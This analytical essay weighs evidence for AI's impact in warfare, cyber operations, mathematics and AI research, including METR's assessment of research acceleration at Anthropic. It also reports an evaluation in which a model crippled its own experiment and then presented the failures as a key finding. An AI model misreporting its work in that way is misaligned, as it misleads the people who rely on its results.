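The best-documented system is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the software company Palantir stepped in. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines images with radar, satellite and text data on one screen so that officers can pick and track targets faster. By September 2026, it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, Croxton, 2026). This shows that the military relies on Maven, but not that Maven helps it win.

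There is some evidence that Maven saves work. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that about 20 soldiers using it could roughly match a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that the software identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for soldiers. In snow, the software's accuracy fell below 30%. Newer versions may well be better.

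An American raid in Syria in 2019 shows why finding more targets may not lead to better results. While special forces attacked the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. The detection did not show who was inside, and the commander called in an attack on the vehicle. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) reports the account of a survivor named Barakat, who said friends were driving him home from work at an olive press. Barakat lost an arm, and both of his friends died. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

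Shabibi also examined Somalia, where American forces began using Maven in December 2017. He found that harm to civilians increased after that, and no evidence that AI had reduced it. The Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, and the number of strikes went up. That alone could have caused more deaths, though the headline of his version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), makes it easy to blame the software. The findings do count against officials who say that AI has made targeting more precise, because they ought to have evidence for it.

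In Ukraine, some drones can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target that a person has chosen, so jamming the radio link no longer stops them. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that this raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, an army needs one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. These are field estimates, not results of a controlled test, but even half that improvement would matter. Russia has developed similar drones, so the gain hasn't given Ukraine a lasting lead. The software is also narrow and fits on a small chip, so its success is weak evidence of what AGI would add.

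In August 2023 the Pentagon announced that its Replicator drone programme would field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, an unusually specific promise whose number and date made it easy to check. That November, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) described immense technological and staffing challenges. By the August 2025 deadline the Pentagon had received only hundreds of the systems, according to press reports.

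**Language models.** In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December it opened a chatbot service to its roughly three million staff. Analysts can use the models to summarise reports, translate documents and draft plans, which probably saves some time. But neither the contracts nor the number of staff with access shows that plans or intelligence assessments have improved. In February 2026 Pruet and colleagues wrote that either AI wasn't yet capable enough to change the foundations of national power or nobody had worked out how to use it for that. This is fairly strong evidence because it comes from within OpenAI, which sells these models to the government.

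At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI could propose targets faster than people can verify them, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officers will end up clicking "accept, accept, accept". The concern had grown since a deadly strike on a school in Minab during the Iran war. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone (2026), for *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The developer's opinion about the risk is informed, but only an investigation with access to military records could show whether AI contributed to the mistake.

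### Why outsiders can't measure the effect

Outsiders can't compare strikes with and without Maven because the Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes the software assisted. They also can't rely on the military's count of civilian deaths, as Barakat's case shows. Militaries choose which successes to publicise, and companies that sell them AI have no reason to object.

Even with full access, a fair comparison would be hard. Commanders might use AI mainly for urgent strikes, which are riskier anyway, or mainly for easy ones. New software often arrives with new drones, new rules and a new commander, and the enemy changes its behaviour in response.

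There can also be too few strikes to detect a benefit from AI. Suppose AI cuts the share of strikes that harm civilians from one in ten to one in 20. Researchers would need about 1,150 strikes, half of them with AI, to have a 90% chance of detecting even an improvement that large. The American military announced only about 145 strikes in Somalia from 2017 to 2019, so Shabibi's failure to find a benefit there doesn't show that none existed.

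A government could test the claims officials already make about the speed and accuracy of military AI without publishing its secrets. It could randomly assign units in exercises to plan with or without AI and have independent officers score the results. It could also introduce an AI system in randomly chosen units first and let inspectors with security clearances compare those units' strikes with the strikes of other units. Neither test would show whether AI makes a country more likely to win a war.

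### Cyber capability

The evidence is much better for cyber operations, because anyone with the right skills can check whether a flaw in a program or a cryptographic scheme is real. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that one of its models, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was designed to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. The model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to run, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

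The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Each additional bit doubles an attacker's work, so going from 128 bits to 64, for example, makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack exposed no secrets. But the result shows that a model can find weaknesses in a code that specialists missed when they tried to break it.

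AI is also finding flaws in ordinary software. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in November 2026 that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 flaws since January, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, the same share as before.

That share is somewhat reassuring, because it should have risen if AI had made every flaw easy to exploit. But 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 flaws, and the same share of the 2025 total is fewer than 700, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled. The figure also leaves out attacks nobody has noticed, and a military preparing for war would try to keep its best ones hidden. Total damage could therefore be growing even though the share is flat.

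Defenders have the same tools, and they can look for flaws in their own software before anyone else sees it. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any full year before, and that the company credited language models for the volume. Elsewhere, repairs are falling behind. Infosecurity Magazine described a VulnCheck review of the flaws listed in Anthropic's public ledger. The review counted 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the people who maintain the software, so only about 4% had a confirmed fix. Users then have to install each fix, which can take years for a power station or a warship. AI may therefore help attackers more at first and defenders more later, once the old flaws are gone.

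Governments took the cryptographic findings most seriously. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, urged organisations to switch immediately to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. In its notice, the NSA called recent discoveries by AI companies "a significant threat", but in a joint statement with two other agencies that day, it found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026).

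Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new quantum-resistant standards, but they brought forward their own switch to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

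The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported that the Trump administration had asked for a pause, and that it was unclear whether every company had agreed. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. The NSA challenged the reports on December 8 (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), so what the agency asked for remains disputed.

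VandeHei wrote that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that independent experts agreed there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. Researchers expect the attacks to improve, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that organisations should be able to replace any encryption code quickly rather than trust a particular one.

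The NSA, the main US code-breaking agency, has told everyone to upgrade their encryption, which is fairly convincing evidence of capability but weaker evidence of a lasting military advantage. A government that alone knew of such a weakness in encryption could secretly read its rivals' messages, as Britain read Germany's in the Second World War. But American banks and agencies depend on the same cryptography as those rivals, so the government warned them, and its advice is just as useful to China. New encryption also can't protect messages that adversaries have already copied. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later.

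## Mathematics: goals met, and how far the success carries over

Anyone with the right training can check a mathematical proof. Mathematics also has goals that people set long before they could have tailored them to AI. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million each for solutions to seven Millennium Prize Problems. By 2020 a group of computer scientists had challenged developers to build an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These goals had no deadlines, but they left little room for argument about what counted as success. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, and by the end of November 2026 they had helped to solve two of the six Millennium problems that were still open.

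### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

At the Olympiad, secondary-school students have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve six problems in total, with a full written argument for each. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of the six within the students' time limits. Both models scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. The Olympiad's own graders marked Google's solutions, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. A year earlier, Google's systems had reached only silver standard. People translated the problems into a formal language for them beforehand, and some solutions took up to three days.

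Olympiad problems have known answers, though, and strong students find them in an afternoon. AI's early results in research were more modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the right field might have obtained any of these results in a few months.

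**The unit distance conjecture.** In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row, one unit apart, give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid can give more. If neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart, each point well inside the grid has 12 others exactly one unit away, because 3² + 4² = 5², and this makes about 6*n* pairs. Erdős showed that with still finer grids the number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n*, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that for some arrangements the number of pairs grows at least as fast as a fixed power of *n* greater than 1. Nine mathematicians from outside the company checked the proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls it the first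 time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

**The Jacobian conjecture** dates from 1939 and concerns rules made of polynomials, such as the one that turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*). Subtracting the square of the second number from the first undoes this rule. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches or shrinks space around each point, and for this rule it equals 1 everywhere. The conjecture is that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial rule undoes the original. By July 2026, a counterexample from work with Anthropic's Fable model had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. A mathematician can check the counterexample by calculating its determinant and confirming that it sends two different points to the same point, which means no rule can undo it. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA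 who published an explanation of the counterexample that month, noted that it was extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.

In September an internal OpenAI model solved a Millennium problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It proved that the equations can break down even when a flow starts out smooth. This was only the second Millennium problem to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The controversy was about how OpenAI had treated Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who were working on a rival proof. OpenAI denied all the allegations, and in November the two mathematicians published a stronger result. In October OpenAI had also released 706 significant results in a single day, an event mathematicians now call "The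 Drop".

**VP ≠ VNP.** The determinant of a square grid of numbers is a sum of products, some added and some subtracted. For a two-by-two grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, it is *ad* − *bc*. The permanent adds all the same products, giving *ad* + *bc*. It is much harder to compute, although its formula looks simpler. For a grid of 100 rows, a shortcut gives the determinant in about a million steps, while the standard method for the permanent needs around 10³². Since the late 1970s, computer scientists had believed that no such shortcut exists for the permanent, but nobody could prove it. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that their models had written. Both came with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the most important result of the year in his field, "for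 now". The proofs don't settle the better-known P ≠ NP problem, which is about ordinary computer programs.

**The Riemann hypothesis** was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Prime numbers look irregular, but a simple formula estimates how many there are up to any limit. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the formula's errors to the points where the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that all the important zeros lie on one straight line, which would keep the errors small. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

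In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. On November 20 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a full proof. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports his account that he steered the search, starting in a simpler mathematical setting and moving to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof was therefore joint work between a model and an expert who had been drawn to the problem since his student days. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

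The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, independent mathematicians had checked it with several different programs, and Williams notes that the proof could be wrong only if all of them had unnoticed bugs. The one job left for people, according to *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026), was to make sure that the theorem in the code really is the Riemann hypothesis. For that they need to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses.

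### What mathematicians got

In mathematics, unlike in medicine, the model's output is itself what people asked for, so testing the capability also shows most of the impact. These results are therefore much stronger evidence for the industry's claims than anything in the medical or military cases.

People might have proved the Riemann hypothesis fairly soon without AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months before, and they are still working through it. If it holds up, AI will have brought the proof forward by only months or a few years. Nobody has presented a comparable result reached without AI for the Jacobian conjecture or VP ≠ VNP.

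Mathematicians also want to understand *why* a theorem is true. Tao said in March that they prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution should require a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between existing kinds. Alpöge's proof may contain either, but nobody can tell yet. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Even within mathematics, then, AI has done best at producing valid arguments, which a computer can check using Lean. No program can reliably check whether an argument is illuminating.

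### Why models learn checkable tasks faster

Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 works. Developers use this in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a program scores the model's attempts at a problem. Nobody has to know the answer in advance or wait for a real-world result.

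A checker remains useful after training because it can reject failed attempts, so they do little harm. Suppose a model finds a valid proof only once in 1,000 attempts. Over 5,000 independent attempts, it has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one, and the checker will identify it. A model with the same success rate at suggesting treatments would be useless to a doctor, who has no program that can reject the wrong ones.

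How quickly a model can learn a task in this way depends on how long each score takes:

| Task | What provides the score | Time for one score |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | A proof checker | Seconds to hours |
| A program with tests | A computer that runs the tests | Seconds to hours |
| A plan for a research project | An expert who reads it | Hours |
| A vaccine given after melanoma surgery | Relapses in a randomised trial | Two years or more |
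| A pill to prevent Alzheimer's, taken from age 50 | Diagnoses in a randomised trial | Perhaps 20 years |

A developer could score many millions of proofs in the time the larger melanoma trial took to test one vaccine. A simulation or laboratory test can give faster feedback on a cancer treatment, but a model trained on that feedback would learn to find treatments that do well in the simulation or test rather than in patients.

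The pattern of recent progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's capabilities, found signs of faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that the speed-up might not extend to work that is harder to check. Skill also doesn't carry over perfectly between checkable fields. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model set a record in mathematics but scored below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software.

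### METR's tests of judgement

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. Most of its tasks had answers that a computer could check. Its November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two of the new tasks, which test judgement.

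In one of them, models had to design new ways of testing AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The task requires choosing something worth measuring and noticing how a model could score well without having the ability being tested. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year ago were "clearly below" it. These findings are hard to reconcile unless a design can be competent without being one METR would use. The scores also come from one organisation's staff, who may prefer designs that resemble their own.

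In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used a collection described in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), since METR (2026) had used it to test Opus 5.5 in September. According to *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), it contains 287 positions and 763 human-written critiques of them. A human rater scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, including strength, clarity, and whether it addresses a central part of the position. A model reads the position and the critique, scores the same seven qualities, and loses points for every difference from the human's scores.

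This is a clever way to quantify something vague, but the score measures agreement with a person, not truth. A model that noticed a flaw the rater had missed would lose points. Other people would lose points in the same way, so their higher scores are still informative. They might mean that models reason worse about philosophy, or only that people share more of each other's tastes.

METR had already seen an AI model show poor judgement in research. In June it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, METR found that the model chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI hype, welcomed METR's move towards open-ended tests and was not surprised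 that models fell short on them.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tried to find out whether models could do its own employees' jobs. In the first full round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). For each task, Epoch listed the requirements it would expect an employee's work to meet, and a model's score is the share it met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

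The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, when a careful researcher would have suspected the setup.

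The next round, in November, tested six models, including newer ones from the same companies. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

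A model can score 82% and still rarely complete a whole task. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It would meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. At 97% per requirement, it would do so a little more than half the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how the share of tasks completed to the required standard can stay low for a long time despite good scores, and then rise quickly. Until then, somebody still has to find and correct the mistakes, which helps explain why good scores have so far had little economic effect.

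The test covers only eleven tasks from one small research group, so it can't represent the whole economy, and Epoch's work probably requires more judgement than most office jobs. Epoch's staff wrote the requirements and graded the results by hand, so another organisation might have been more lenient. Employees' first drafts don't always meet every requirement either. Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

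### A lasting boundary or a closing lag

These results could mean that current training works well only where a computer can check the answer, and that judgement will require a different method. They could also mean that judgement is improving in the same way, but a year or two behind skills that a computer can check.

GPT-6.2 Astra provides some of the best evidence for a boundary. It scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks, where it roughly ties with Fable 5.2, but both Astra models averaged 65% on Epoch's own work. Better benchmark scores evidently don't guarantee better judgement. The models' preference for their own work is also a problem, because a developer who wanted to train judgement cheaply would use models as graders, and these graders would reward the wrong things.

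Evidence from inside the companies supports this too. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's tasks, which are easier to do and to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), compares data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from benchmark scores. Naam calculates that the extrapolated length of task that models can complete 80% of the time is 33 times what OpenAI's data show and 41 times what Google's show, and he finds that the gap is growing. The extrapolation predicts METR's results from another index, which may explain part of the gap, but it seems unlikely to be off by a factor of 33.

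The case for a lag is that scores on messy work are rising, in some cases quickly. Opus 5.5 came out about level with METR's bar within a year of its predecessors falling clearly below it. Anthropic's best model gained 17 points between Epoch's two rounds, a large improvement if Epoch kept the tasks and grading the same. Scores have also risen on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. People judge whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system met this standard on 2.5% of the projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, which means it still fails about five projects in six. The newer models also had better supporting software, so not all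 of the gain came from the models.

The lag looks more likely for most office work, because the line between checkable and uncheckable tasks isn't fixed. An expert can grade a research plan in an hour. If developers needed 100,000 graded plans to train a model, the grading would take one person about 50 working years and cost roughly $10 million at $100 an hour, a small sum for companies that spend billions on data centres. Nobody knows how many examples it would take, and a model might learn to impress the graders instead of planning well. But Epoch's lists of requirements are already a crude version of such a scoring system, and the Olympiad models learned to write proofs in ordinary language, which are harder to check automatically than formal ones.

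Feedback is harder to buy in fields where results come slowly. No developer could run 100,000 cancer trials, or fight 100,000 wars to find out which strategy works. For those tasks, AI would have to apply judgement learned elsewhere, and the tests so far give little reason to expect that to happen automatically. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain difficult to establish. It may therefore take several more years of such tests to find out whether AI faces a lasting limit or only a delay in medicine and defence, the fields where the companies have promised the most.

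## AI that speeds up AI research, measured at Anthropic

AI research gives much faster feedback than medicine or war. A researcher can test an idea for a better training method on a small model and often have a score within hours or days. AI companies therefore hope to hand over much of this research to AI and use the resulting better models for everything else. If those models then do more of the research, they can help produce still better models, a loop called recursive self-improvement. It is the most concrete route anyone has proposed from today's AI to superintelligence. Unlike most of the promises about medicine and defence, it has a mechanism that can be written as an equation, and there are now some early measurements.

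### When the loop speeds up

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three stages. First, a more capable model does more research work. This work raises total research effort, which also depends on having chips for experiments. The greater effort then produces an even more capable model.

Two effects pull against each other. Each better model adds to the research effort, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so the next ones take more work. A simple model from the economics of innovation combines the two:

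(dS/dt)/S = k·E^a·S^(−b)

Here *S* is the level of software, meaning how much AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and the left side is its growth rate. *E* is research effort. The exponent *a* measures how strongly more effort raises the growth rate, *b* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and *k* is a constant.

If AI does all the research, *E* rises in proportion to *S*, and the growth rate of *S* is proportional to S^(a−b). When *a*/*b* is above 1, each doubling of *S* takes less time than the last. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, each takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes eight and a half months and the third six, and the equation predicts that *S* becomes infinite after 3.4 years. That is impossible, so the equation must fail at some point, but software could improve enormously before then. With *a*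 = 0.5 and *b* = 1, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, so progress slows down even though AI does all the work. If *a*/*b* is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

Nobody knows *a*/*b* with any precision. In principle, researchers can estimate it from history, because in the long run it equals the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that AI algorithms improve roughly threefold a year, or about 1.6 doublings. That makes *a*/*b* 1.6 if research effort doubled each year over the same period, and 0.8 if it quadrupled. Effort includes people, chips and the quality of the ideas, so it is very hard to measure precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

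The need for experiments makes acceleration harder. Suppose research work and computing power matter equally, so that effort is the square root of their product. Doubling the work on the same chips then raises effort by only 41%, and *a*/*b* has to exceed 2, rather than 1, for growth to speed up. If every chip is already running a promising experiment, more researchers may add almost nothing. Companies can buy more chips, but then progress depends on how fast factories can supply them.

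Davidson and a colleague, Tom Houlden, guessed in 2025 that with computing power held fixed, software improves by 0.4 to 3.6 doublings each time research work doubles, with a middle estimate of 1.2. Anything above 1 means acceleration, so the range leaves open whether progress would accelerate. Even below 1, fully automated research would be much faster than today's, but it wouldn't keep getting faster.

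### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29, doing the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

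METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI built the index because any single benchmark is useful only for a limited time. Weak models fail nearly every question, and strong ones eventually answer nearly all of them. The index assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each model a capability, using the values that best fit all the known scores. It can then compare two models that never took the same test by using tests that each shares with other models.

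On Anthropic's version, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This figure depends on the method and on whose models are included. The last column below shows the speedup from AI alone, using METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In the main estimate, the pace rose by 0.9 times its earlier level, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times that level.

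| Analysis | Pace compared with before October 2025 | Pace with AI's contribution alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Lower end of the 95% confidence interval | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Upper end of the 95% confidence interval | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Lowest of the alternative analyses | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Highest of the alternative analyses | 2.9 | 2.5 |

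Based on all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR suggested that the result across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

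METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the acceleration. It was much less sure of the 80% figure, and thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

Readers can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential, and METR states that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration and its analysis of several bottlenecks, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement on both points. But METR has shown that it will contradict Anthropic. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic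 risk report, METR wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Accounts also differed on whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, provided AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that the overall figure was above two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.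 The confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody could say with much confidence whether the speedup was above or below two.

### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She reasons that models improve through both better algorithms and more computing power. If each normally supplies half the progress and computing power keeps its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If experiments and research work matter equally, getting three times the output from the same chips takes nine times the work. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use them up, so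 she estimates about ten times the work, but stresses that the true number could be much higher or lower.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra notes is surprisingly close. That agreement is weak evidence, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on average when they were allowed to use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but there is no sign that people's estimates have. The difficulty of judging one's own speed-up was one of METR's reasons for giving little weight to a staff survey that Anthropic had cited. Counting output can also mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer was producing eight times as much code by the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this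 almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

The calculation also gives some reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. If ten times as much research work only doubles progress, much of the work is wasted, probably because it has to wait for experiments. Another tenfold increase might not achieve much more unless Anthropic also had many more chips.

Davidson thinks the assessment is evidence that more capable models produced far more research work than he expected. He infers that this work raised total effort at least somewhat, because progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. That counts against the extreme view that only chips matter, but it doesn't exclude the more moderate view that a shortage of chips will cap progress at several times today's pace. He finds an accelerating loop more likely than before, but thinks it "could still go either way".

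That is a reasonable reading, because *a*/*b* can't be inferred from the measurement. Progress speeds up for a while whenever AI takes over a growing share of the research, whether the ratio is above or below 1. The difference would become obvious only after AI does nearly all the work, when progress on the same chips would keep accelerating if the ratio were above 1 and start to slow if it were below.

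### Other explanations for the acceleration

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on AI doing research. OpenAI's scores on the ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited that change to AI doing research, since the coding agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's scores began a similar acceleration in late 2025. Each company's progress sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training later.

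This would also explain why the acceleration is smaller when METR includes everyone's models. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It thinks AI has since become the main cause, but its reasons are secret. Anthropic's faster pace has lasted a year, but that doesn't help settle the cause, because OpenAI's faster pace lasted too. If Anthropic accelerated again without a new training method, nostalgebraist would find that much harder to explain.

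Another possibility is that the data show a single jump. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored far above its predecessors, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the company may have given it more computing power than the trend would predict, or tuned it more heavily to its internal benchmarks. In the first case, the pace could fall back once computing power returns to trend. But scores kept rising after the jump for the later, unreleased models in METR's chart. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart with a jump at Mythos and a new trend afterwards, and found that the trend was still 1.63 times as steep as before. This is much less than the 1.9 times estimated with no jump, because the one-time gain is no longer counted as part of the trend.

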